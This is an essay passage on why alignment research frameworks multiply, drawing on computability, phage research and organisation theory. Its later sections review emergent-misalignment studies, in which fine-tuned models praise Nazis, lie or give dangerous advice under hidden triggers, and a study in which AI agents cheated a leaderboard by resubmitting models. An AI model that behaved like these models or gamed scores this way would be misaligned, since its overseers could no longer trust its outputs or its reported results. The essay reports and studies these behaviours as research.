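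The definitions of computability proposed by 1936 turned out to be equivalent, though a count of frameworks that year would have suggested that the field was rapidly splitting apart. Church and Stephen Kleene proved that the first two definitions pick out the same functions. Turing learned of Church's work only after writing his own paper, and in August 1936 he added an appendix outlining a proof that his machines compute exactly the functions that the lambda calculus can define. Post's worker was so similar to Turing's machine that the equivalence was easy to see.

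The proofs work by showing that each system can imitate the other. A Turing machine can carry out a substitution in the lambda calculus one symbol at a time. A lambda expression can encode the machine's tape, position and internal state, then calculate what they will be after the next step. Repeating the calculation reproduces the whole run. Each system can therefore compute every function the other can, so a proof that a problem is beyond one applies to both. Later researchers could use whichever definition made their problem easiest and still rely on results proved in the others.

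This is the clearest evidence that having many frameworks need not prevent cumulative work. Work accumulated because somebody connected them. It helped that all four were stated precisely and were attempts to define the same thing, which was what a person can calculate by following rules without any ingenuity. Most alignment frameworks meet neither condition. A proof like Turing's could settle Ngo's suspicion that iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling may have been equivalent, but only if someone first stated all three proposals precisely enough.

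The proofs showed that the definitions agreed with each other, but no proof could show that they matched the informal idea of a mechanical procedure. Gödel was unconvinced by Church's proposal until Turing's analysis of what a human calculator does changed his mind. As in thermometry, agreement among candidates was good evidence, but researchers still had to judge whether the definitions captured the right concept.

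Novelty also helped Turing get published. Church had already published the negative answer to Hilbert's question, but Max Newman, who had taught Turing at Cambridge, argued that Turing's paper still deserved publication because its method was so different. Turing still related his framework to Church's, which fits the forum commenter's claim that academics have to connect their reinventions to earlier work. But Turing could prove the connection as a theorem in a few months, and many alignment researchers can't do that with their frameworks.

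### The phage group and its treaty

The last case, phage research, is closest to what people who want alignment to be more cumulative hope for, because researchers changed how they worked together while the problem stayed much the same. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, but in the 1920s and 1930s researchers disagreed about whether they were viruses. Félix d'Hérelle said they were, and the Belgian microbiologist Jules Bordet doubted it. *From plaques to pocks* describes how this dispute became mixed up with another about who had discovered the phenomenon. The electron microscopist Thomas Anderson later recalled "conflicting reports, groundless speculations, and heated but pointless polemics", as quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993).

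Macfarlane Burnet and Martin Schlesinger had laid the foundations of modern phage research by the mid-1930s, but hardly anyone continued their work. Schlesinger died in 1936 and Burnet moved to another field soon afterwards. According to the National Academy of Sciences, neither left any disciples. A small field can fail to accumulate results simply because two people leave it, even if nobody is rewarded for novelty.

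Max Delbrück, a German physicist, came to phages almost by accident. He went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 to learn fruit fly genetics, but found its jargon too hard to master in a reasonable time. After missing a seminar on phages by Emory Ellis, he went to ask Ellis what it had been about. Ellis showed him clear spots on a layer of bacteria, each marking where a single virus had multiplied. Counting the spots took very little equipment, and Delbrück asked to join in.

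Over the next few years Delbrück began to work with Salvador Luria and Alfred Hershey. In 1943 he and Luria published an experiment on how bacteria become resistant to phages. If contact with the phage causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of acquiring it, so the number of resistant cells should vary between separate cultures only as much as random sampling would produce. If resistance comes from earlier mutations, the numbers should vary far more, because a mutation five doublings before the end of growth leaves 32 resistant descendants, while one at the last moment leaves a single resistant cell. Luria thought of the comparison, Delbrück worked out the mathematics within two weeks, and the experiments showed that the bacteria had mutated before they met the phage.

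Most other phage researchers couldn't yet build on one another's work in this way. Until 1944, most of them used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so two laboratories might disagree only because they had studied different viruses. Delbrück therefore negotiated what became known as the phage treaty. According to the National Academy of Sciences, those who joined agreed to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, which all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. *Temporal Stability and Genetic Diversity of 48-Year-Old T-Series Phages* (Subedi and Barr, 2021) confirms that this let laboratories compare their results, which had previously come from a random collection of viruses and hosts.

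The group chose the seven phages without a theory to guide it. They had in common only that they could destroy that strain of bacteria. Three of them, T2, T4 and T6, later turned out to be closely related, and the other four to be very different from one another. The group hoped to learn what genes were made of and how a phage copied itself, and it agreed on what to study and how to count before it agreed on an explanation.

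The treaty followed an earlier attempt to bring order to the field. In 1935 Vladimir Sertić and his colleague Boulgakov published a system for classifying phages at d'Hérelle's private institute in Paris. *Vladimir Sertić* notes that it addressed the inconsistent naming of phages and helped establish the authority of d'Hérelle's laboratory. Its strains reached many research centres, and some of its names survive, but most researchers kept using their own phages. A classification helps people describe whatever phages they study, but it doesn't get them to study the same ones, as the treaty did.

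Delbrück also recruited people who would honour the agreement. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State, with an entrance test in basic mathematics. The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 students. Of the roughly 130 who attended the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Eight people attended the first phage meeting, in 1947, and hundreds attended later ones. In the 1950s Seymour Benzer used T4 to map the fine structure of genes. Richard Epstein and Robert Edgar then produced a large collection of T4 mutants. *Genomes of the T4-related bacteriophages as windows on microbial genome evolution* recounts that they shared these mutants freely with other scientists.

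Unusual funding from the Rockefeller Foundation helped. The foundation offered Delbrück his original fellowship without being asked. When he took a junior post in physics at Vanderbilt University in 1940, it paid half his salary on condition that he had half his time free for biology. He kept that post for seven years. The foundation was less keen to fund coordination, and in 1949 it refused to pay a fellow's fare to a phage meeting, saying that it didn't send fellows to private coffee mornings.

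The phage group shows that coordination can make a young field cumulative before it has a full theory. It is weaker evidence that the treaty was responsible. Better methods, patient funding, the courses and an unusually persuasive leader all came within a few years of each other, and Luria and Delbrück had produced their most famous result before the treaty existed. The group's results also didn't convince everybody. John Northrop, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1946, rejected Delbrück's account of how phages form, partly because the two men disagreed about what made a good experiment.

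Phages were also unusually convenient to study. A single virus produces about 200 more in half an hour, so a researcher could learn that an idea was wrong the same day. Conceptual alignment researchers could agree to work on one set of toy problems, with the shutdown problem an obvious candidate, but they couldn't discover their mistakes by experiment as quickly.

A shared standard also has risks. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*, point out that Luria and Delbrück's results might have been harder to interpret if they had used a different strain of *E. coli*, because bacteria have other ways to resist phages. If the whole field had standardised on such a strain, its researchers might have been confused for years.

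### The sciences that never converged

All four of these fields turned out well, which is largely why anyone still studies how they began. John Heilbron's opening essay in a volume edited by Blum, Gavroglu and colleagues (*Introduction*) discusses the historian Herbert Butterfield's warning against judging the past by how closely it resembles the present. Science especially invites such judgments because it progresses. Butterfield advised historians to pay attention to the losers, but in Heilbron's opinion he didn't avoid the problem himself.

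The distortion could be large. Suppose 100 young fields each had many rival frameworks, and only 30 ever converged. If historians wrote about 27 of the fields that converged and seven of those that didn't, nearly 80% of the fields in the history books would have converged, compared with 30% of all 100. A reader might reasonably conclude that having many rival frameworks is just an early stage that most sciences pass through.

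Astrology never got past this stage. Kuhn mentions that it was once an integral part of astronomy and then carried on in increasing isolation from professional science. It had centuries of practice, a large literature and paying clients, but its basic claims were false, so coordination could not have saved it. The social sciences are a fairer comparison for alignment research because their subject matter is real. In 1962, Kuhn thought it an open question whether any part of them had yet acquired a paradigm.

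The same bias affects the remedies. Historians remember Delbrück's treaty because molecular biology grew out of it, and Sertić's classification is much less famous. Dozens of other agreements to share materials or definitions may have achieved nothing and left little trace. A better study would list the fields that existed at some early date, perhaps every subject with its own journal in 1850, and follow all of them whether or not they succeeded. Until someone does that, we know from the history that young fields can accumulate results despite having many frameworks, but we cannot usefully estimate how often they do.

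## Do frameworks also multiply in established fields with strict journals?

Frameworks seem to have multiplied in organisation theory, the study of how companies and other organisations work, even though its major journals reject most of what they receive. In 1982 Pfeffer, who taught organisational behaviour at Stanford, compared the field to a weed patch in which theories, terms and measures proliferated. In 1993 he thought that, if anything, it had become more diverse and its researchers argued more about the rules. This seems to count against one forum commenter's claim that referees make authors build on earlier work, which would leave established fields with fewer neglected frameworks than alignment has.

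### Theories that nobody tests

In *Reconsidering theoretical progress in organizational and management research*, Edwards (2010) argues that management theories have proliferated because the publication process and the field's norms reward building new ones. Researchers often equate developing theory with building new theory, and according to Edwards, they have never rigorously tested most of the resulting theories.

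*Bridging the Great Divide Between Theoretical and Empirical Management Research* (2014) compared the propositions, or general claims, in 20 highly cited theory articles with the hypotheses in 361 empirical articles that cite them. It reports that the vast majority of the propositions never became hypotheses.

These theories were famous, so obscurity can't explain the neglect. A shortage of studies probably can't either. If each theory article had contained ten propositions, there would have been 200 to test and 361 empirical articles that could have tested them. The comparison may miss some tests, because researchers can test an idea without citing its source, and some propositions may not be worth testing. Still, the finding suggests that referees are better at getting authors to acknowledge earlier theories than to extend them.

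*Low Heed in Organization Theory* (McKinley, Wood and Moon, 2011) describes a field whose members pay little attention to each other's contributions. It cites Hambrick (2007), among others, for the complaint that researchers seldom test published theories. Researchers also seldom replicate each other's studies, they define and measure the same concept in different ways, and there is little division of labor between theorists and data collectors.

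McKinley and colleagues explain the cause using a 1993 study of aircraft carrier flight decks. Crew members picture the whole operation and fit their own actions to it, and the more carefully they do this, the more reliable the operation is. Organisation theorists have no shared picture of what an organisation is and how it relates to its surroundings, so they have nothing to fit their contributions to. This is close to the preparadigmatic explanation, while Edwards explains much the same record with a version of the incentive explanation.

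Halbesleben, Wheeler and Buckley (2004) examined three samples of theory articles from the *Academy of Management Review* to find out what distinguishes theories that get tested. The articles that led to empirical tests tended to propose study designs, methods and ways of measuring the concepts. They also had concise introductions that drew on quite different academic fields, and ended by repeating why the theory was needed.

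All these articles appeared in one journal, so their authors probably faced similar rewards. The difference therefore seems to come partly from how easy each theory was to check. The evidence is only suggestive, because the comparison was qualitative and authors who proposed a study may have chosen easier questions. But alignment researchers could copy the practice with little extra work by ending each new framework with a specific claim for someone else to prove or an experiment for someone else to run.

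### Strict referees without shared standards

A high rejection rate doesn't show that referees agree on what makes a good paper, and may even suggest that they don't. Pfeffer reports a study by Hargens of 30 scholarly journals, in which those in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60% or more of submissions, while those in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science typically accepted 20% or less. Lack of space didn't explain the gap, because changes in the number of submissions had almost no effect on rejection rates. Pfeffer attributes the gap to differences in agreement, since authors who know what their colleagues will accept waste less effort on papers that fail.

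He also cites a journal editor's estimate from 1992 that at most major social science journals, two referees' overall recommendations on the same paper correlated at only about 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Asking more referees helps, but slowly. If *r* is the correlation between any two referees, the average verdicts of two separate panels of *k* referees correlate at

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

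When the correlation between two referees' ratings (*r*) is 0.25, the average ratings of two separate two-referee panels correlate at 0.4, and panels need 12 referees each to reach 0.8. A different pair of referees could easily have accepted a paper that one pair rejected.

Referees who disagree about whether a theory is correct may still agree that it is new. This would help explain why weak standards favour novelty in particular, which evidence about celebrity and personal connections doesn't explain. This is an inference, but it fits what Pfeffer saw in his own field. Editors and reviewers seemed to want novelty, and there were "great rewards for coining a new term". Divisions of the Academy of Management, the main professional association, often gave awards for new concepts but not for studying or rejecting existing ones.

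Pfeffer didn't measure how much these rewards changed what people wrote. But the editors and award committees he describes rewarded new terms, much as LessWrong voters are said to. This happened even though organisation theory had referees, so the lack of referees on forums can't be the whole reason alignment frameworks multiply. Incentives could still be the cause in both fields.

### Predictions too vague to fail

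Theories may also be neglected because they give researchers little to work on. *Methodological Wishes for the Next Decade* (Aguinis and Edwards, 2014) points out that most management theories predict only the direction of an effect. For example, a theory might predict that employees with more freedom are more satisfied. Researchers then test whether the correlation differs from zero.

Predicting only whether a correlation is positive or negative is a much easier test than it sounds, and a theory can pass it fairly often by chance. Aguinis and Edwards note that variables with no conceptual connection tend to correlate at around 0.2 to 0.3. Suppose two such variables have a true correlation of 0.2, and somebody guesses its direction at random. A study of 200 people would find statistically significant support for the guess about 40% of the time, compared with 2.5% if the true correlation were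 zero.

Aguinis and Edwards use the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1978 description of how such theories end. People are enthusiastic at first and apply the theory to several areas. Then negative and inconsistent results come in, its supporters make excuses for them, and eventually everyone loses interest. Nobody has refuted the theory, so the next theorist doesn't learn which part was wrong.

They recommend that theorists make more specific predictions. A theorist could give a range for the correlation, say 0.4 to 0.6, or predict that one effect will be larger than another, so that a result supporting one theory counts against its rival. They think exact predictions like those in physics would be hard to justify in management, but that ranges are feasible.

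The vagueness comes partly from the subject, since people and organisations are complicated and hard to predict. Aguinis and Edwards also mention that management is a relatively young field, although the journal that published their article had existed for 50 years. But they trace the persistence of weak tests partly to graduate training and to reviewers who tolerate them, both of which a field could change.

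Authors may also gain from being vague. McKinley and colleagues list the opportunity to use open-ended concepts "as a source of discovery and scholarly reputation" among the advantages of the present state of organisation theory. People with quite different interests can use a loose concept, and it is harder to prove false than a precise one. Rewards and a difficult subject seem to work together here, because the difficulty makes vague theories acceptable and their authors then have little to gain by making them more precise.

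### Careful measurement and little shared theory

Industrial and organisational psychology, the study of people at work, has a different problem. Webster and Starbuck (1988), in *Theory Building in Industrial and Organizational Psychology*, argue that the field progressed very slowly. They blame a lack of agreement on theory, too little effort to explain observations with theory, and too much confidence in drawing conclusions straight from data, rather than too much theorising. When the American Psychological Association's division for the field had to consider how to improve research, it decided that the problem was methodology.

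According to Pfeffer, Webster and Starbuck found that the relationships researchers reported on a set of topics were getting weaker over time. In a cumulative field, one would hope to see them strengthen as better theories and measures replaced worse ones. Webster and Starbuck also drew on a 1982 survey that asked people in the field to name the main research needs of the next 10 to 15 years. The 105 respondents made about 146 suggestions, 106 of which each came from only one person.

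That survey probably exaggerates the disagreement. People answering an open question rarely think of the same thing, and many respondents might have endorsed each other's suggestions if they had seen them. Asking everyone to rank the same 20 problems would have measured agreement better. (Nobody seems to have run such a survey of conceptual alignment researchers, though it wouldn't be difficult.) Even so, Delbrück's phage researchers would surely have given more similar answers. The psychologists thought carefully about how to measure things but didn't agree nearly as well on what to find out.

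Pfeffer also mentions a 1984 study in which Miner compared 24 theories of organisation on usefulness, scientific validity and how often scholars mentioned them, and found little connection among the three. If that is right, the theories people talked about were not especially likely to be valid or useful. The incentive explanation would predict this, because reputation can make a theory popular. So would the preparadigmatic explanation, if scholars couldn't tell which theories were valid. But the comparison assumes that somebody could rate validity, which counts slightly against the preparadigmatic explanation.

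### How economics and political science came to agree

Pfeffer argues that agreement in a field doesn't depend only on its subject. Economists agree much more about theory and method than researchers who study organisations do. Both groups study people, and he sees little evidence that economic behaviour is easier to predict or understand than behaviour in organisations. He concludes that a field's level of agreement depends substantially on who holds power in it.

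In Pfeffer's account, a small elite controls the journals and the best jobs in economics and reserves them for people who accept the discipline's standards. He suggests comparing the editorial board of *Econometrica*, a leading economics journal, with those of the Academy of Management's journals. The Academy deliberately spreads its positions across regions, types of university, career stages and theoretical perspectives. Pfeffer calls this attractive as an ideal but unlikely to produce consensus.

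He gives two examples of people outside the consensus in economics. Robert Reich, a lawyer, led Bill Clinton's economics transition team in 1992. The *New York Times* reported that trained economists thought his work lacked the rigour of mathematics and economic theory, and that this was one reason he didn't have tenure at the Kennedy School. Michael Piore had tenure in the economics department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but many economists, whatever they thought of his work, said privately that he wasn't really an economist because he didn't think like one.

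The comparison with economics is weaker than Pfeffer suggests. Prices and quantities are easier to measure than the culture of an office, so economists may have found it easier to agree on methods whoever was in charge. His example of population ecology partly avoids this problem, because it is a branch of organisation theory. It studies how whole populations of organisations change, somewhat as biologists study species. Most of its researchers used the same statistical method, often with the same computer program. They studied the same outcomes, cited the same literature and agreed on which problems to tackle next.

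Pfeffer had often heard population ecologists say that researchers must publish quickly, because other people's work would make their results obsolete within a year or so. In conceptual alignment work, researchers usually worry that nobody will follow up their results at all. The population ecologists' wider field gave prizes for new concepts, yet their work still seems to have been cumulative. So the field's taste for novelty can't have made cumulative work impossible for researchers who shared a well-defined problem. This favours the preparadigmatic explanation, although the evidence is only Pfeffer's impression, and population ecology may simply have attracted people who like cumulative work.

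Political science, by contrast, seems to have become more unified. In a survey published in 1972, Lodahl and Gordon asked academics to rank seven fields by how much agreement they had, and political science came last. By 1993, Pfeffer thought it was probably one of the social sciences with the most agreement. Since the 1960s, political scientists had adopted many of the methods and assumptions of economics, including the assumption that people act out of calculated self-interest. If politics itself hadn't become any simpler, as presumably it hadn't, then a field can become much more unified while its subject stays as hard as before.

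Pfeffer suspects that in fields like these a close-knit group with a single outlook deliberately took over positions of power and imposed its views, sometimes gradually and sometimes surreptitiously. He says that somebody should study this history. He offers no second survey to show how far political science had moved, and he doesn't show that its theories predicted events any better after the change. Political scientists may therefore have come to agree more without their theories becoming more accurate.

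Money helps to keep a field in either condition. Lodahl and Gordon found that the most distinguished physical science departments had about three times the overall funding of lower-quality ones, compared with about one and a half times in the social sciences. Pfeffer argues that when money and talent are spread thinly, researchers find it harder to form networks that might help them reach agreement. Funders in turn are less certain of getting results from a field without agreement.

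### The case for leaving a field divided

Some organisation theorists think the divisions are good, and a few have argued that nobody could remove them. McKinley and colleagues recount that Burrell and Morgan sorted the field by two questions in 1979. One was whether organisations exist independently of the people observing them or only through the meanings people give them. The other was whether theorists should concentrate on social stability or on conflict and radical change. The answers give four paradigms, and Burrell and Morgan argued that these rested on such different assumptions that combining them was impossible and undesirable.

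Anyone who accepts this claim has a principled reason, rather than a vain one, to leave work in the other three paradigms alone. Better standards wouldn't remove that reason, because researchers in different paradigms wouldn't accept the same standards. Some later theorists disputed the claim, and the field argued about its foundations for decades. In an early exchange about whether metaphors belong in organisation theory, two participants usefully noticed that the sides held different philosophies of science, but the debate otherwise resolved little.

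Pfeffer's 1993 article caused the fiercest argument. Cannella and Paetzold (1994), in *Pfeffer's Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, read him as recommending that a small elite control publication and force a consensus by excluding dissenting views. Pfeffer had written that he wasn't saying how researchers should settle the trade-off between agreement and diversity. But he also warned that organisation studies was ripe for a hostile takeover, perhaps by economists, so his critics' reading is understandable.

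The best-known reply to Pfeffer's article was Van Maanen's *Style as theory* (1995). Pfeffer's article began as an honorary lecture to the Academy's organisation theory division in 1992, and Van Maanen gave the following year's lecture. Van Maanen called himself an anti-theorist and compared Pfeffer's lecture to a fire that he had come to put out. He objected to the call to narrow the field's range of topics and theories. He offered the work of Karl Weick, who co-wrote the flight deck study, as an example of how to write theory.

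In *Mortality, Reproducibility, and the Persistence of Styles of Theory*, his answer to his critics, Pfeffer (1995) first recalled the viciousness of the recent American election campaigns, then repeated that agreement helps a discipline compete for resources. The debate was about whether researchers should take more notice of each other, but McKinley and colleagues observe that his critics mostly talked past him and that he sometimes talked past them.

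McKinley and colleagues still defend part of what Van Maanen wanted to protect. Researchers without a shared picture of their subject are free to ask unusual questions, and some develop intriguing ideas that a stricter field would have discouraged. McKinley and colleagues recommend only a cautious increase in attention to other people's work. This seems right, because the case for plurality is a better reason to have many theories than to leave them untested. Van Maanen could still write in his own style if other people examined Weick's claims.

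Pfeffer's own position also leaves room for variety. He lists five things researchers can disagree about: which questions matter, how to measure the relevant variables, how to collect and analyse data, which theories to use, and how to decide which answers to the first four are more fruitful. A field that disagrees about all five will almost certainly make no significant progress. But different theories and methods can help as long as researchers share basic goals and have rules for dropping the options that do badly.

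By this standard, conceptual alignment work is probably weakest on the last item. Kwa may be right that researchers broadly share a goal, but they have few agreed rules for deciding that a framework has failed. Adding reviewers to the Alignment Forum would not automatically supply those rules, because the reviewers would come from the same field and might agree no better than the social scientists did. They could insist on a decent literature review, which would at least reduce the renaming of old ideas. To get more extensions, they would probably also have to ask authors what result would count against the framework, and be willing to publish the paper that found it.

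## Does alignment work accumulate when its problems can be checked?

Emergent misalignment is a good candidate for comparing a checkable problem with an open-ended one, because alignment researchers have tried to check it. The term refers to the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on one narrow fault. Researchers usually produce it by fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples.

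Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an early follow-up, notes that the effect did not arise after training on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational. These controls made the claim specific enough for others to test.

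Researchers began to extend the result within months. If rewards for novelty were the main reason conceptual frameworks don't get extended, we would expect extensions to be rare here too.

### What later researchers took over

By June 2025, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had reproduced the effect at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used 44 prompts from the original study, graded the answers more strictly, and checked samples of the flagged answers by hand. They then generated 6,000 queries in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

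They also looked for a cause inside the model, using sparse autoencoders, which other interpretability researchers had developed. When a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse autoencoder rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and researchers hope that each feature will represent something people can recognise. According to Arb Research, the long-term aim is to identify deception and other misbehaviour from a model's activations.

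The autoencoder in the OpenAI study had 2.1 million features. Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 whose activity had risen after the bad training, strengthened each one, and identified the ten with the most control over misalignment. Strengthening the most effective one, which they called a "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned versions behave better.

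Turner and colleagues made the effect much easier to study. They released datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports, and showed that the effect appears in small models, and even when training changes only a tiny add-on to the model's weights. Their datasets now partly serve as a shared standard, as the seven standard phages did for Delbrück's group. Three of the 2026 papers discussed below train models on them, which makes their results much easier to compare than if each team had made its own datasets.

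Researchers with other interests have also started to use emergent misalignment as a ready-made test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a large open model on risky financial data to test a method of improving a model's answers by adjusting its activations. The fine-tuning raised the model's rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%, and two versions of the method brought it down to 24.2% and 20.8%.

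### Fixes and explanations that failed

This line of work has also produced many refutations. Wang and colleagues reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues retested this fix along with two others: diluting the bad examples with good ones, and telling the model during training that the bad behaviour is acceptable. All three suppressed the misalignment on the standard questions, but it returned when a question resembled the training data.

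In one of their experiments, the training data consisted of recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, a model trained on a mixture that was 20% insecure code seemed almost perfectly aligned until the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, after which 22.3% were misaligned. The fixes made misaligned answers less common, but even 10,000 harmless examples did not remove this weakness.

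The same paper corrects the original study, in which Betley and colleagues found no misalignment after training on insecure code requested for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues found it in GPT-4.1, a later model, when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose. Betley co-wrote the correction, so in at least this case a researcher spent time finding a flaw in his own best-known result.

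Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, started from one of Turner's datasets and trained a model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. About 40 good examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted the second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. They also found that the onset of misalignment didn't reliably come with the sudden change in the add-on's weights that earlier work had linked to it. These results mostly come from one model and one dataset, so they show that length can mislead researchers but are weak evidence of how often it has.

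New results then cast doubt on a proposed explanation. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different datasets share a common direction in their activations. Most of their similarity scores were above 0.8, where 1 means the directions are identical. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, August 2026) reported similar scores, but only when comparing models trained on advice. In one open model, the directions for medical and financial advice scored 0.77, while those for medical advice and insecure code scored −0.04, meaning they had essentially nothing in common. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical-advice model made it more misaligned.

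Li and colleagues' less dramatic explanation is that the bad behaviour spreads to prompts the model already represents as similar to the training data. They measured this similarity before fine-tuning, and across 12 combinations of model and dataset it predicted quite well which prompts would later get harmful answers. Two months earlier, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This gives some independent support to at least part of Li and colleagues' explanation.

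Turner's small models, Soligo's shared direction and Li's refutation followed Betley's discovery, making a sequence of four connected pieces of work in less than two years, compared with three in eleven years for corrigibility.

Refutations still don't reach everyone quickly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (October 2026), Haseeb and Tahir looked for attention heads that misaligned models have in common. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. They ranked 368 heads in each of three small models, and three heads appeared in every model's top five. Replacing a model's top five with the corresponding heads from before fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 50.7% to 12.5% in the model trained on financial advice, and from 38.9% to 22.9% in the one trained on medical advice. Replacing random heads in the same layers had much less effect.

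This builds directly on Turner's datasets and Soligo's direction. But all three models were trained on advice, and Li and colleagues also found a shared direction in models trained that way. The obvious next test is a model trained on code. Haseeb and Tahir discuss Soligo's result without mentioning the objection to it, though they may well have finished most of their work before the objection appeared.

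### Many demonstrations and one old measure

Work on emergent misalignment has accumulated unevenly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that researchers have induced the effect with many new kinds of training data, including unpopular aesthetic tastes and scatological answers, but that most studies still score a small set of questions in roughly the way the first paper on the effect did.

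This comparison is useful because the problem can be checked whether researchers show the effect in a new setting or fix the measure everyone uses. Far more chose to show it in a new setting. A taste for novelty would explain that, but new demonstrations are also quicker to produce. They also show how general the effect is, so they count as extensions under the definition used here. But the measure needed work, because other researchers had found that the reported rate depends heavily on the format of the answers and shifts substantially when a different model grades the same answers.

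Domingues and colleagues built a replacement that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, from sycophancy to hostility towards humans, on 3,202 test items. They excluded items from the subject a model was trained on, since a model trained to give bad medical advice hasn't generalised if it just gives more of it. They also compared most of the bad training sets with a matched set of good answers to the same prompts. Across eight models and 13 datasets, they found that two models can have the same overall rate of misalignment but misbehave in quite different ways. They trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so some of the differences between individual models may be due to chance.

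Rival explanations also persist because there is no common measure. One is that fine-tuning strengthens a misaligned persona the model already contains, another is that the model infers a bad intention from the data, and a third is that the training process itself is the cause. Domingues and colleagues say that these explanations lead to competing predictions but can't be tested against one another because their supporters have used different code, data, models and training set-ups.

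Wang and colleagues found their toxic persona feature active in every misaligned model they examined, including one trained on insecure code. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that code and advice produce unrelated directions. But Wang's group studied GPT-4o with an autoencoder, while Li's group studied open models with a simpler method, so both could be right. Outsiders can't easily repeat the autoencoder analysis because it requires access to GPT-4o's activations, so some claims in this line of work can be checked mainly by employees of one company.

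So research on emergent misalignment looks more like phage research just after the treaty than like a mature science. Its researchers share materials and a rough way of counting, and they correct one another, but they haven't agreed on an explanation. This suggests that a field needs much less agreement to build on its own results than the word "paradigm" implies.

It is also probably an unusually good case. Its follow-up work makes it an obvious choice, and choosing a case for that reason introduces the same bias as studying only the sciences that succeeded. Navaie found no citation of an independent check in ten mostly experimental alignment papers, but also found that the papers did best at stating their limitations. Readers could often have known what to test next, though nobody had necessarily tested it.

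### AI agents with a forum and a leaderboard

A study of AI agents comes closer to a designed experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents have no careers or grants at stake, so their work might show how research proceeds without the usual human rewards.

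Four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the leaderboard, chose a training method, and wrote a short paper describing it. The paper had to cite at least five earlier works and could not report results, because the agent wrote it before training anything. Once an automated monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the result on several benchmarks, and the agent posted its score and code to a forum that the other four could read.

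A method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on the benchmarks, so agents couldn't do well by improving on one benchmark and neglecting the rest. For example, if a method closes 50% of the gap to a perfect score on one benchmark and 2% on another, the ordinary average is 26% but the geometric mean is 10%.

The agents produced 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which human researchers had submitted ideas, the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unfair, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

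It is less clear whether the agents built on each other's methods. They could copy and extend any code on the forum, and their methods became more complex as a run went on, as one would expect if they did. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a run on sycophancy, the best score after 150 methods fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. But they tried each condition only once, and a version with a saved literature review but no internet access scored 29.4%, about six points above the full set-up. Since losing the internet presumably doesn't help, chance can probably produce a gap about as large as the one they found for the forum. A better test would compare the code snapshots and count how often one agent started from another's code.

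The agents did settle on common approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. This convergence isn't strong evidence that the agents built on one another's work either. Chen and colleagues attribute it to the dominant literature, which all five agents had read, and the agents were also copies of the same model.

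In an experiment on jailbreaks, some teams of agents received five different human ideas, one per agent, and others received a single idea to share. By a standard measure of diversity, the first group began with the equivalent of about 3.7 equally popular types of method and the second with about 2.8. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and both groups were down to about 1.3 in the second half of the runs. Teams with no human ideas did at least as well as the others. With a quick and visible score, the agents didn't produce a surplus of rival approaches, even when they were given several to start with.

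The leaderboard was itself an incentive, and some agents tried to exploit it. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". The study had replaced the incentives of votes and reputation with a score that rewarded a new method and a small repair to an old one equally.

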